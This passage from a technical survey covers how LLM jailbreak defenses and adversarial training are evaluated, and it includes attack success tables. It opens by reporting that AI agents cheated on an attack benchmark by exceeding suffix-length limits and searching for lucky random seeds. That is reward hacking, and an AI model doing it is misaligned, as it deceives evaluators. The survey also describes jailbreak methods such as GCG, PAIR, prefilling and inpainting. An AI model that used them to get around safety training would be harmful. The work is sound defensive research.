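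Most of the new methods combined and tuned existing ideas, and the agents did much worse without the library of published attacks. Some agents also tried to cheat. After running out of real improvements, one made the suffix longer than the rules allowed and searched for lucky random seeds. These tricks improved its training score but not its results on new targets, so an evaluator needs to keep some targets hidden from the agent.

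*AutoRISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) used an agent to attack models without access to their weights or gradients. The agent edits a program that writes attack prompts, and keeps each change only if the score improves. In tests on GPT-4.1, the average attack success rate (ASR) late in the run was 46% when the agent could adjust only numerical settings, 64% when it could also add new types of prompt, and 79% when it could rewrite the whole program. On models the agent had not attacked, the finished prompts had an ASR 17 points higher than the strongest existing collection. Producing two sets of 200 prompts cost $116 and took about 15 hours.

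Those prompts are now a fixed list, so testing a new defense would mean repeating the search against that defense. *Claudini* proposes this kind of automated attack as the minimum that any new defense should withstand.

### Disputes over cost and comparability

Developers rarely dispute the results of a successful attack on their defense. Tramèr and colleagues contacted the developers of all 13 defenses, and everyone who replied accepted the results. Disagreements are usually about which attackers a defense should have to stop.

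The developers of random resizing dismissed an attack that averages over many random choices as "computationally impossible", and PixelDefend's developers said that attacking their whole system would take too much computation. Both attacks turned out to be feasible. Athalye and colleagues argue that evaluators should not artificially limit the attacker's computation, since making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make a defense more robust. Nasr and colleagues also assume an attacker with a lot of computing power. They accept that a defense can be secure because breaking it takes too much computation, as in cryptography, but not if a cluster of processors can break it in a day.

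Making attacks take more effort can still matter in practice, especially against casual attackers, and Nasr and colleagues consider detectors useful for that purpose. A developer who makes this argument should claim that the defense increases the effort required and measure the increase. For MetaSecAlign, the increase was small. The search attack needed a median of 37 queries to succeed, compared with 14 on the Llama model that MetaSecAlign was made from.

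Researchers also disagree about how much access to assume the attacker has. Schwinn and Geisler acknowledge that embedding-space attacks are unrealistic for models whose weights are private. The developers of one image defense told Athalye and colleagues that their defense might be stronger if the attacker did not know exactly how it altered the images. Developers can legitimately claim robustness against such an attacker if they state this assumption in the threat model, but that claim is weaker than white-box robustness.

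Results from adaptive attacks are also a poor basis for ranking defenses. Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to break each defense and generally tested it on the benchmark the defense's developers had used. They warn against comparing the resulting ASRs between defenses. Even for a single defense, results vary with the set-up. Their attack on Circuit Breakers reached an ASR of 100%, while the strongest attack by Limbach and colleagues reached 62% on a Llama 3 model with the same defense, using different requests and a different budget.

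### Why a failed adaptive attack is not proof

When an adaptive attack fails, the defense may be robust, or the attacker may have missed a method that works. For example, JBShield's developers tested it with an adaptive attack that tried to lower the toxicity score and raise the jailbreak score, and the attack never succeeded. Derya and Sunar used a similar attack, which lowered the toxicity score while the jailbreak score stayed high, and succeeded on almost half of the requests. The original attack's code is not public, so nobody can tell which detail explains the different results.

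Derya and Sunar's own replacement for JBShield needs the same caution. It measures how strongly the model's internal activity points toward refusal, at three layers and five token positions, and flags prompts whose pattern looks unusual. It detected all 164 suffixes from their attack on JBShield. When they then attacked it with full knowledge of how it works, their best attack reached an ASR of 7% and used 13 times as much compute.

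With 100 requests, an observed rate of 7% is compatible with a true rate of roughly 3% to 14% for that attack. Most searches ran close to the limit of 600 steps without succeeding, so a longer search might do better. The attack was also limited to adding a suffix. PAIR, which rewrites the whole request in natural language, was not designed to evade the detector, yet the detector missed 42% of its prompts. An attacker free to choose a method would probably start with PAIR.

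A failed attack is stronger evidence of robustness if the same attack succeeds once the evaluator switches off the defense's randomness or detector. Independent attackers also help because they don't share the developers' assumptions. Nasr and colleagues ask developers to publish their code and to give people an easy way to try prompts by hand.

The evidence for some defenses doesn't depend on how hard anyone tried to break them. Nasr and colleagues left out systems in which an assistant plans all its actions before it reads any outside data, because an instruction hidden in that data cannot change the plan and most of their attacks would have been certain to fail. Such systems can handle only tasks whose steps are known in advance. Mathematical guarantees for image classifiers are also limited. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), the guarantees from a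 leading method typically cover only changes so small that a person could still fail to notice larger ones.

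## Inspecting the loss surface around the inputs

An attack tests only the points it reaches. An evaluator can also examine the loss surface around an image, meaning how the loss changes as the input moves away from the original. This can help explain why an attack fails and usually takes much less computation than a strong attack, but it doesn't count errors as an attack does.

### When one gradient step is enough

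FGSM is exact when the loss is linear in the box of allowed changes to the input, meaning the gradient is the same everywhere in it. The more the gradient varies within the box, the less reliable the single step becomes.

Gradient alignment measures this change. It is the average cosine of the angle between the gradient at an image x and the gradient at a random point x + η in the box around it:

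𝔼 [ cos(∇ₓL(x), ∇ₓL(x + η)) ]

The alignment is 1 if the loss is linear in the box and close to 0 if the two gradients have unrelated directions.

Local linearity error compares predictions with actual losses. For a change δ, it is the difference between the loss at the altered image and the loss that the original gradient predicts there:

| L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ · ∇ₓL(x) |

*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training* (Kim, Lee and Lee, 2021) introduced a third measure, distortion. Among the images that a model classifies correctly both before and after a full FGSM step, distortion is the share that it misclassifies somewhere in between. Kim, Lee and Lee check 100 points along the step for each image.

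A loss that depends on two pixels is enough to compute all three. Suppose an attacker may brighten the pixels by amounts a and b, each between 0 and 1, and the loss is

0.2 + 2a + 2b − 4ab

As before, the model makes an error wherever the loss exceeds 0.69. At the original image, the gradient is (2, 2), so FGSM brightens both pixels fully. Linear extrapolation from the gradient gives a loss of 4.2 there, but the actual loss is 0.2, so the linearity error is 4. Halfway between the two images, the loss is 1.2 and the model fails. It fails at 71 of 100 evenly spaced points on the line between them, so this image counts toward the distortion. The gradient at any point (a, b) is exactly opposite to the gradient at (1 − a, 1 − b), so the cosines cancel and the alignment is 0. The loss is highest, at 2.2, when the attacker brightens only one pixel, which FGSM never does.

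High alignment shows that FGSM is accurate, not that the model is robust, since a linear classifier has an alignment of 1 even if tiny changes to the input fool it. Distortion covers only one line through the box, so it would miss the intermediate stage of collapse that Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli found, in which the errors lay off that line.

### The collapse of gradient alignment

In 2020, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, measured alignment while training a CIFAR-10 network with FGSM at 8/255. Around epoch 23, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch. Accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to zero, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Before that, the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% above the loss under FGSM, so the single step had worked almost as well as the longer search.

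Kim and colleagues tracked distortion over a 200-epoch run with random starts. Distortion appeared at epoch 22, when PGD-7 accuracy fell, and disappeared around epoch 45, when robustness returned. After about epoch 72, the network collapsed again and did not recover. Networks trained with two-step PGD or TRADES showed no distortion. Both measures changed at about the same time as PGD accuracy, so they are more useful for explaining a collapse than for predicting it.

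Andriushchenko and Flammarion found the same collapse in a very small network, with a single convolutional layer of four filters. One filter turned into an edge detector, which greatly amplifies small differences between neighboring pixels. Slight noise in the image could then switch many of the network's units on or off, which changed the gradient. Setting that filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse in deeper networks.

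They also used linearity to explain why random starts help. With a random start and a step of length α, the average Euclidean length of the change to an image with d pixel values is at most

√d · √( −α³/(6ε) + α²/2 + ε²/3 )

With a random start and the step of 1.25ε that Wong and colleagues recommended, the perturbation has a length of about 0.89ε√d. When ε is 8/255, a plain FGSM step of about 7/255 has the same length. The linear prediction of the loss is more accurate over shorter distances. With early stopping, plain FGSM with steps of 7/255 reached 45.35% accuracy under PGD-50, nearly the same as the 45.60% reached with random starts. With steps of 8/255, it reached only 36.35%.

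Another experiment suggests that training doesn't need pixel changes of varied size if the search chooses their signs well. It used PGD-10 but moved every pixel change to −ε or +ε before training on it, as FGSM does. The network reached 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD-10 training.

Their regularizer, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the FGSM training loss:

λ · 𝔼 [ 1 − cos(∇ₓL(x), ∇ₓL(x + η)) ]

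where λ sets the strength of the penalty. FGSM with GradAlign did not collapse at any limit they tested on CIFAR-10, including 24/255 and 32/255, whereas FGSM with random starts had no robustness left at 10/255. Clean accuracy was the same as with PGD-10 training, and the gap in robustness narrowed. But training took three times as long as plain FGSM, because the program has to differentiate a quantity that already contains gradients. On ImageNet, plain FGSM did not collapse at 2/255 or 4/255, so GradAlign was unnecessary there.

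Raising the alignment prevented the collapse, so the two don't merely coincide in time. However, high alignment is weaker evidence of robustness in models trained to have it, as with Xie and colleagues' logit distance.

### Gradients concentrated in a few pixels

*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* looks at a single gradient instead of comparing two. FGSM moves every pixel value by the same amount, whether the loss depends on it strongly or hardly at all. The participation ratio estimates how many of the d pixel values matter. If gᵢ is the slope for pixel value i, then

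PR₁ = (sum of |gᵢ|)² / (sum of gᵢ²)

The gradient's participation ratio, PR₁, equals the number of input dimensions, d, if all the gradient's components have the same size, and 1 if only one of them is nonzero. The cosine between the gradient and the FGSM direction is √(PR₁/d). On CIFAR-10, where d is 3,072, a participation ratio of 768 gives a cosine of 0.5.

In FGSM training on CIFAR-10, the participation ratio dropped sharply as the network collapsed. The paper reports that an "entropy gap" fell at the same time. It compares two averages of the logarithm of each pixel's share of the total slope, one weighted by those shares and one unweighted. The gap is zero when all the shares are equal, so one would expect it to grow as the gradient concentrates. But it can still fall if the smallest slopes grow, because they strongly affect the unweighted average. This makes the entropy gap harder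 to interpret than the participation ratio.

The paper's training method uses both quantities to set how evenly it spreads the change to each image across pixels. When the gradient is concentrated, pixels with small slopes change less. On ImageNet at 6/255, the method reached 19.79% accuracy under PGD-50 with ten restarts, compared with 16.49% for FGSM with random starts and 0.08% for plain FGSM. At 2/255, where plain FGSM had not collapsed, the method had no advantage (37.94% against 38.21%). It adds about 2% to FGSM's training time.

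These results fit the idea that concentrated gradients cause the collapse, but shorter steps could also explain them. Changing some pixels less makes the whole change shorter, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion had already found that shorter steps help.

### Scores for gradient masking

A single metric for gradient masking would save evaluators from designing a new attack for each suspicious model. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) tested several candidate metrics on 25 CIFAR-10 networks. The table shows two of these metrics at a perturbation limit of 8/255. The table's linearity error is the error for the predicted class's logit, divided by that logit's actual value.

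| Network | Cosine between FGSM and PGD | Linearity error | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 0.72 | 0.43 | 35.0% | 29.5% | 27.5% |
| FGSM training, sound | 0.70 | 0.30 | 33.5% | 27.5% | 26.0% |
| FGSM training, collapsed | 0.07 | 3.37 | 73.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Feature scattering | 0.48 | 2.01 | 71.5% | 67.5% | 39.0% |
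| Ordinary training | 0.06 | 3.85 | 43.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The scores were most useful for the feature-scattering network. Its accuracy was 67.5% under PGD and 67.0% under the gradient-free SPSA attack, so neither result gave reason to doubt its robustness. But its cosine was well below those of the sound networks, and its linearity error was several times higher. AutoAttack then reduced its accuracy to 39.0%.

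In the last row, a network with ordinary training scores as badly as a collapsed one, although it has no defense that could have failed. The scores measure only how irregular the loss surface is, so a bad score does not prove that a defense has failed. Scores also vary between architectures, so an evaluator needs a robust network of the same design for comparison. Gomes acknowledges that the scores are based on intuition and experiments, not theory.

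He considers the best scores to be the cosine in the table and a similar one that compares successive PGD steps. Both depend on PGD, so, like Pan's cosine, they can look normal on a network where PGD fails. The average size of the gradient does not depend on PGD and was also informative for these networks (0.397 for the collapsed network and 0.020 for the PGD-trained one). But a network with greatly enlarged logits has gradients close to zero, so it would look even better than a robust network by this measure.

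### What a loss plot leaves out

Papers on defenses often include a picture of the loss surface. To make one, a researcher picks an image x and two directions u and v, and computes the loss on a grid of points:

L(x + αu + βv)

The values of α and β give the position on the plot, and the loss gives the height or color. Kim and colleagues used the FGSM direction for one axis and a random direction for the other. In their plots, a region of errors appears between the original image and the full FGSM step and grows as training continues.

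The choice of directions largely determines what such a plot can show. Suppose the loss on a CIFAR-10 image is linear and the slopes for all 3,072 pixel values have the same size. FGSM chooses the sign of each pixel value's change so that the effects on the loss add up. With random signs, most of the effects cancel, and the net change in the loss is typically about 55 (√3,072) times smaller. If FGSM raises the loss by 5.5, a random change of the same size alters it by about 0.1. A plot along two random directions would therefore look flat even though this network has no robustness.

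A smooth loss plot can't rule out gradient masking, because it covers only two of the thousands of input directions, usually for one image and at a limited number of grid points. Including the FGSM direction in the plot helps, but a collapsed network may still make errors at points the plot doesn't cover.

Averaging over many images at least removes the risk of an unrepresentative example. Gomes plotted the mean loss along the gradient direction. The loss rose slowly with distance on robust networks, but on networks with masked gradients it rose steeply close to the image and then quickly fell.

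### Overconfident text classifiers

*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan and colleagues, 2024) found illusory robustness in language models that classify text and are almost certain of every answer, right or wrong. A well-calibrated classifier, by contrast, is right 90% of the time when it gives a probability of 90%.

Most attacks on such classifiers try many small edits and keep those that reduce confidence in the correct class. Suppose the correct class leads by 2 in logits, so its probability is 88%. Replacing one word cuts the lead to 0.5 and the probability to 62%, so the attack keeps the edit. If the developer multiplies all logits by 100, both probabilities round to 1, and the attack discards the same edit because it measures no drop in confidence.

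The researchers tested this with DeBERTa, a pretrained text model, on movie reviews labeled positive or negative. The attacks included PWWS, which replaces words, and DeepWordBug, which changes characters. The researchers enlarged the logits of an ordinary classifier and also trained classifiers with several adversarial methods. One of these methods, DDi, unintentionally made its models extremely confident because it normalizes gradients during training. Adding the same step to PGD training had the same effect.

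To remove the effect, the attacker divides the logits by a constant called the temperature, chosen to best fit the model's probabilities to a set of labeled examples. The attacker then attacks the rescaled model and tests the altered texts on the original model.

| Classifier | PWWS | PWWS after rescaling | DeepWordBug | DeepWordBug after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 20.4% | – | 20.1% | – |
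| The same, with enlarged logits | 59.3% | 20.5% | 65.6% | 21.6% |
| DDi adversarial training | 61.1% | 23.1% | 66.7% | 22.9% |
| PGD training | 26.7% | – | 26.1% | – |
| PGD training with normalized gradients | 64.5% | 25.2% | 67.0% | 25.7% |

All five classifiers were 88% to 89% accurate on unaltered reviews. Enlarging the logits never changes a prediction, so the rise from 20.4% to 59.3% cannot be a real gain in robustness. After rescaling, DDi was only about 3 points more robust than ordinary training.

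Attacks that need no gradients can also have this problem. Enlarging the logits raised accuracy under BAE, which uses only the classifier's output, from 31.4% to 37.7%. Altered texts transferred from the ordinary classifier reduced DDi's accuracy, but less than rescaling did. The standard way of choosing the temperature failed for a classifier made extremely unsure of its answers, so Raina and colleagues searched for the temperature at which the attack did best. This lowered accuracy under PWWS from 25.2% to 20.9%.

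Rescaling serves the same purpose as AutoAttack's logit-ratio loss, and it is simple enough to include in any evaluation of a text classifier, including classifiers that screen prompts for a chat model. The experiments did not cover models that generate text. The problem is less likely to affect GCG, which raises the probability of an unlikely reply, because the gradient of its loss stays large when that probability is close to zero.

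### What a surface means for text

Tokens are discrete, so a language model has a continuous loss surface only over the embeddings. Replacing a token is a long jump on that surface, so GCG, like a full FGSM step, relies on a local gradient that may not accurately predict the loss at the new point. An evaluator can measure this error by comparing the change in loss that the gradient predicts for each candidate token with the actual change. If the predictions are much worse on the defended model than on the undefended one, the defense has probably masked the gradients.

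Even an accurate loss surface may not show whether an attack succeeds. *Corrupted but Correct* (2026) used PGD to alter images so that a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, would describe them with a chosen three-token caption. The loss fell almost to zero, but the attack still failed when the model generated its own text. The loss for each token is computed as if the model had already produced the correct tokens before it, which may not happen during generation. With longer targets, averaging the loss over tokens can also hide a failure. If the first of 20 tokens has a probability of 10% and the model is certain of the rest, the average loss is only 0.12, but nine out of ten replies start differently.

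The objective also affects the shape of the surface. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) plotted two losses over changes to an image. The surface was spiky when the loss required exact words and smoother when it rewarded similar meanings. An irregular surface may therefore come from the evaluator's objective rather than the defense.

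In *Gradient Cuff*, Hu, Chen and Ho (2024) plot the model's behavior instead of a training loss. They define the refusal loss of a prompt as the probability that the model does not refuse it, and estimate it by checking ten replies against a list of refusal phrases. To get a surface, they add the same small vector to the embedding of every token. In their plots, the surface is steeper around harmful prompts than around harmless ones.

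Their defense uses this difference to detect jailbreaks. It rejects a prompt if the model refuses more than half the time or if the surface around the prompt is too steep. Across six kinds of attack, checking steepness raised the average share of jailbreaks rejected from 69.8% to 88.3% on Llama 2 and from 29.6% to 74.3% on Vicuna. The defense also rejected 2% to 3% of harmless prompts. When the PAIR attack took the defense into account, the rejection rate for its prompts on Vicuna fell from 69.4% to 35.6%.

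The measured steepness may be partly sampling noise. If a model refuses a prompt 30% of the time, two estimates from ten replies each typically differ by about 0.2 by chance. The method divides such differences by 0.02, so even a flat surface would appear to have slopes of around 10. For a harmless prompt that the model never refuses, the estimate is zero. The detector can still work, because refusing a prompt only some of the time is a warning sign, but its results are weak evidence about the shape of the surface.

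### Risk across alternative first tokens

In *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation*, Zhou and Wang (2026) keep the prompt fixed and vary the first token of the reply, without using embeddings. For each of the 100 most likely first tokens v, they make the model start its reply with v, sample 100 continuations, and have a judge count the harmful ones. This gives a risk h(v).

Weighting these risks by the probability of each token gives roughly the usual attack success rate. Suppose a model starts with a refusal 95% of the time and is then always safe, but starts with another token 5% of the time and is then harmful in 90% of cases. Its attack success rate is 4.5%, but an attacker who can choose the first token gets a harmful reply 90% of the time.

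They tested three open models on 100 harmful requests without any jailbreak, and selected the requests for which the most likely first token led to no harmful replies. For 53.1% of these requests on Gemma 3, 68.1% on Gemma 4 and 34.5% on Qwen 3.8, at least one of the other 99 first tokens led to harmful replies at least half the time. Finding no harmful replies in 100 samples is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%, which is far below 50%.

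This measurement could help show what safety training has changed. If training lowers the ASR but the risk after other first tokens stays the same, the model has mainly learned to begin with a refusal. A risky first token may be too improbable to matter much in normal use, but it matters if the attacker can prefill the reply.

The risks measured around a plain request don't predict what a jailbreak will do. In 75.6% of the cases on Gemma 4 where a jailbreak made a high-risk token the most likely first token, that token was outside the plain request's top 100. The evaluator therefore has to repeat the measurement for each attacked prompt, using up to 10,000 replies each time. The results also depend on a single judge. If the judge always misreads a certain kind of reply, it could push a token's measured risk above 50%, which occasional random errors could hardly do.

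### Surfaces over weights

Many "loss landscape" plots show how performance changes when the model's weights change and the inputs stay fixed. Pan's path from averaged to collapsed weights is an example. Surfaces over weights are relevant to training and fine-tuning, while a surface over inputs is relevant to attacks on a finished model.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, moved the weights of several models in random directions. Scores for general knowledge, math, coding and safety stayed the same up to a certain distance, then collapsed. For Qwen2.5-7B, they concluded with 99% confidence that moving the weights a small distance leaves the safety score unchanged in more than 90% of random directions. But when they searched for the worst direction, every ability failed at the smallest distance they plotted. The flat regions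 appeared only when they scored answers as right or wrong. When they used the probabilities of the answers, the surface sloped smoothly.

Chen and colleagues argue that fragile weights imply vulnerability to attacks on the input, because changing the embedding layer can affect the model's response to a given input in the same way as changing the input itself. But the equivalent input change may not correspond to any text. They also prove that a larger flat region limits the damage from input changes, but the proof applies to a smoothed version of the model. For an ordinary model, stability under random weight changes is not evidence that it will resist a jailbreak.

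## Cheap adversarial training of language models and how it has been tested

To make a language model resist attacks, developers can train it on adversarial text or adversarial embeddings. Text attacks are realistic but slow. Embedding-space attacks take a fraction of the computation, but a model that resists them may still be vulnerable to an ordinary prompt.

### The price of training on text attacks

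R2D2, a method from *HarmBench* (2024), runs GCG during training and teaches the model to refuse requests that carry the resulting suffixes. To save computation, it runs only five GCG steps at a time instead of the usual 500, but those five steps still take 2,570 forward and backward passes through the model for a single request.

Continuous adversarial training (CAT) changes the embeddings instead. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) introduced it with an attack of ten gradient steps, which takes 20 passes. The paper counts 165.6 million passes for a full R2D2 run and 234,000 for CAT, about 700 times fewer. Part of that saving comes from training on fewer attacked requests, 6,240 for CAT compared with 64,000 for R2D2. The gap is narrower in dollars, since *MixAT* (2025) estimates that training Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter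 model, costs $192 with R2D2 and $20 with CAT.

Latent adversarial training applies the same idea deeper in the model, by altering the activations of hidden layers. It costs about $8 by the same estimate.

### Continuous adversarial training step by step

Each safety example in CAT contains a harmful request x, a harmful reply y₋, and a fixed refusal y₊ ("Sorry, I can't do that"). Let e(x) be the embeddings of the request and p the model's probability for a reply. For each example, the training program does the following:

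1. It changes the embeddings in ten steps, each meant to make the harmful reply more likely: δ ← δ + α · sign(∇ log p(y₋ | e(x) + δ)).
2. It keeps the change to each token's vector no longer than ε. For Mistral 7B, ε is 5% of the average length of a token's vector.
3. It computes the loss and updates a set of small matrices added to the model's layers, a method called LoRA that leaves the original weights alone.

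The loss has three parts:

0.5 · [ −log p(y₊ | e(x) + δ) ] + 0.5 · log p(y₋ | e(x) + δ) − log p(b | a)

The first part rewards the refusal under attack, and the second penalizes the harmful reply. The third keeps the model useful by training it on ordinary prompts *a* and their replies *b*, which make up seven of every eight examples.

The second part has no lower limit, because the logarithm of a probability can always fall further. In early experiments it tended to dominate training, and models for which it reached extreme values stopped answering harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues added cut-offs that almost remove the incentive to lower a part of the loss further once it reaches a set value. R2D2 instead uses log(1 − p(y₋)), which levels off by itself, but when Xhonneux and colleagues tried that version in CAT, they found no model that was both robust and useful.

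A variant called CAPO needs no ordinary conversations. It compares the model under attack with the original model p₀ on the unaltered request:

m = log [ p(y₊ | e(x) + δ) / p₀(y₊ | x) ] − log [ p(y₋ | e(x) + δ) / p₀(y₋ | x) ]

The loss is (m − 1/(2β))². With β = 0.25, it is lowest at m = 2, where the odds of the refusal over the harmful reply are e² (about 7.4) times those in the original model. The loss rises again when m exceeds 2, so training pushes the model less toward refusing everything.

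Xhonneux and colleagues tested the trained models on 40 HarmBench requests. AutoDAN evolves jailbreak prompts with a genetic algorithm, and the in-context attack puts 64 examples of compliant replies before the request.

| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | In-context attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, undefended | 75% | 60% | 87.5% | 97.5% |
| Zephyr with R2D2 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 42.5% |
| Zephyr with CAT | 5% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
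| Mistral, undefended | 87.5% | 65% | 90% | 100% |
| Mistral with CAT | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% | 0% |
| Phi-3 with CAPO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 17.5% |

(The paper's text gives 40% instead of 60% for PAIR on R2D2.) The same preference training without an attack changed GCG's success rate by at most 2.5 points on Gemma and Phi-3, so the embedding-space attack caused the improvement. Robustness to small changes in the embeddings carries over to some text attacks. It carried over poorly to PAIR on Mistral, perhaps because PAIR rewrites the whole request, and the new request's embeddings are far from those CAT trained on.

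### Counting a request as broken if any attack succeeds

*MixAT* reports a stricter score, which counts a request as broken if the plain request or any of six attacks gets a harmful reply. These are the results for Zephyr on 40 requests. PAP rewrites a request using persuasion techniques.

| Training | PAP | PAIR | GCG | Human jailbreaks | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 97.5% | 85% | 100% | 100% |
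| R2D2 | 65% | 7.5% | 0% | 45% | 77.5% |
| CAT | 40% | 42.5% | 5% | 5% | 70% |
| Latent adversarial training | 30% | 27.5% | 20% | 15% | 52.5% |
| PAP prompts only | 2.5% | 15% | 55% | 57.5% | 77.5% |
| MixAT | 0% | 0% | 12.5% | 5% | 15% |
| MixAT with some GCG | 0% | 5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 7.5% |

R2D2 was trained against GCG and resists it completely, but other attacks still succeed on more than three-quarters of the requests. Training only on PAP prompts instead leaves a model vulnerable to GCG.

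MixAT combines the two kinds of attack. In half of the training batches, it first rewrites the request with PAP and then runs the ten embedding steps on the rewritten version, so the model also learns to resist small changes to prompts that are already adversarial. Training on the two kinds of attack separately left 22.5% of requests broken, compared with 15% for MixAT. Generating all the attacks in advance on the original model, instead of updating them as the model changed, raised the any-attack score from 15% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 55% on Llama 3.

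The scores for partly robust models are unstable. Three runs of PAIR on the same CAT model succeeded on 42.5%, 17.5% and 5% of requests, and the any-attack score ranged from 40% to 70%. An evaluator who saw only the 5% result would have thought the model nearly immune. Numerical precision also affects the scores. A CAT model trained and tested with weights rounded to 4 bits had an any-attack score of 67.5%, compared with 90% for one trained and tested without rounding.

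R2D2's low PAIR score in the table also depends on which requests are used. On 40 harmful requests from another collection, XSTest, PAIR broke the R2D2 model 87.5% of the time, while its success rate against the CAT model fell from 42.5% to 0%. R2D2 seems to have learned to recognize the kind of request found in HarmBench.

Transferred attacks also hint that direct attacks on R2D2 missed some weaknesses. PAIR prompts written for a CAT model broke R2D2 on 8 of 40 requests, while PAIR run directly on R2D2 broke it on only 3. The numbers are small, and PAIR doesn't use gradients, so this points to an unlucky search rather than gradient masking. With GCG on Llama 3 trained with MixAT, direct attacks did better, succeeding on 22.5% of requests while transferred suffixes succeeded on none.

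### The distribution gap

MixAT's low scores did not hold up against a newer attack. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, tested several defenses on 100 requests with inpainting, in which a diffusion language model fills in a prompt that would naturally lead to a given harmful reply. The results for Llama 3 8B were:

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Inpainting | Any attack |
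|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| Latent adversarial training | 9% | 15% | 0% | 94% | 94% |
| MixAT with some GCG | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% |
| Diffusion prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% |

Without the inpainting column, the first three defenses would look strong. Circuit Breakers fared no better, with an any-attack score of 94%.

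Hu and colleagues explain the failure by separating two sources of error. One is a training attack that fails to find the worst change near a given prompt. The other is a set of training prompts that doesn't cover the ways people can ask for something harmful. Embedding-space attacks address the first, but most methods don't address the second because they train on a small, fixed set of requests.

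Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), addresses both. For each type of harmful request, it generates 1,000 prompts with a diffusion model, keeps the 16 that work best on the target, and runs CAT on those. At equal willingness to answer harmless requests, a model trained on the 16 best prompts resisted inpainting on 78% of requests, compared with 39% for one trained on the 16 worst. Coverage alone isn't enough, since best-of-N sampling still succeeded on 88% of requests in the row for diffusion prompts without an embedding attack.

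They also prove that the true risk differs from the risk on diffusion prompts by at most 2Mτ, where M is the largest possible loss and τ measures how far the diffusion model's prompts differ from natural ones. This bound is reassuring only if τ is small, and they don't measure τ in their experiments. The proof also assumes prompts drawn directly from the diffusion model, but DAT trains on a selected 1.6% of them.

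DAT's advantage is mostly on inpainting, the method that produced its training prompts, although the test used new requests. DAT scored 8% under both GCG and PAIR, while CAT scored 4% under GCG and 13% under PAIR. Hu and colleagues motivate their work with models that fail when someone translates a request or puts it in the past tense. Testing DAT on such prompts would be a more independent check.

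The inpainting results also vary greatly between studies. Limbach and colleagues found that inpainting succeeded on only 12% of requests against a Llama 3 model with continuous adversarial training (CAT). They used different requests and half as many attempts, and the two models may have been trained differently, so 88% is not a fixed property of CAT.

### Theory and reweighting

Two other papers from 2026 try to improve CAT without changing its attack. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* studies a simplified transformer that solves linear regression problems from N examples in its prompt. An attacker may change M of the examples by up to ρ each. Apart from constant factors and an added constant, the bound on the model's error is

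(1 + Mρ²/N²) · (sum of σᵢ⁴) / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴)

The σᵢ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches its input in different directions. A larger training limit ε lowers the bound for a fixed matrix, but changing ε also changes the matrix that training produces. The added constant does not shrink, so the bound can't show that the error becomes small.

The formula suggests avoiding both very large and very small singular values, so the paper's method, ER-CAT, penalizes the variance of the singular values. On Vicuna, ER-CAT kept much better reply quality than CAT but was modestly less robust. However, the main comparison also reduced the weight of the adversarial loss from 0.5 to 0.1, and this lighter adversarial training could explain much of the gain in quality.

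Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, change how training averages the losses. Their method, WARDEN, gives each attacked example a weight proportional to

exp( L / (λ + κ) )

where L is the example's loss, κ is a small constant, and λ adapts during training. Suppose two examples have losses of 1 and 3. If λ + κ is 10, they get 45% and 55% of the weight, which is close to an ordinary average. If it is 1, the harder example gets 88%.

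On Mistral, CAPO's average ASR fell from 44.1% to 20.6% when λ was recomputed at every step, but rose from 44.1% to 53.6% when λ was fixed at 5, so the reweighting helps only if λ is adjusted well. WARDEN can also emphasize only attacks that training already produces, and Zhang and colleagues warn that it doesn't guarantee robustness to very different attacks.

Their averages cover plain requests, human jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG, but not PAIR or PAP. This choice makes a large difference, as the released CAT version of Zephyr has an average ASR of 5% in their tests but an any-attack score of 70% in *MixAT*.

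### Does catastrophic overfitting occur in language models?

Nobody appears to have published a case of catastrophic overfitting in a language model that generates text. The failures described so far differ in kind from the collapses that Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli studied, in which the weak and strong attacks searched the same small box around each image. PAIR, PAP and inpainting use prompts outside the region CAT trained on, so a CAT model could be perfectly robust inside that region and still fail against all three.

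In Hu and colleagues' terms, poor coverage of prompts causes this lack of generalization, while in catastrophic overfitting the training attack fails to find the worst nearby change. More varied prompts help with the first problem, but the second requires a better training attack or a loss that keeps the attack effective.

The published tests could easily have missed a collapse. The best place to look for one is a version of CAPO that Xhonneux and colleagues trained with a single step of length ε, the closest counterpart of FGSM training. This training reduced GCG's success rate on Gemma from 70% to 7.5%, compared with 17.5% for the ten-step version. But they tested the single-step model only with GCG, which is too unreliable to show whether the single step had stopped working. A multi-step embedding-space attack with the same ε would show this.

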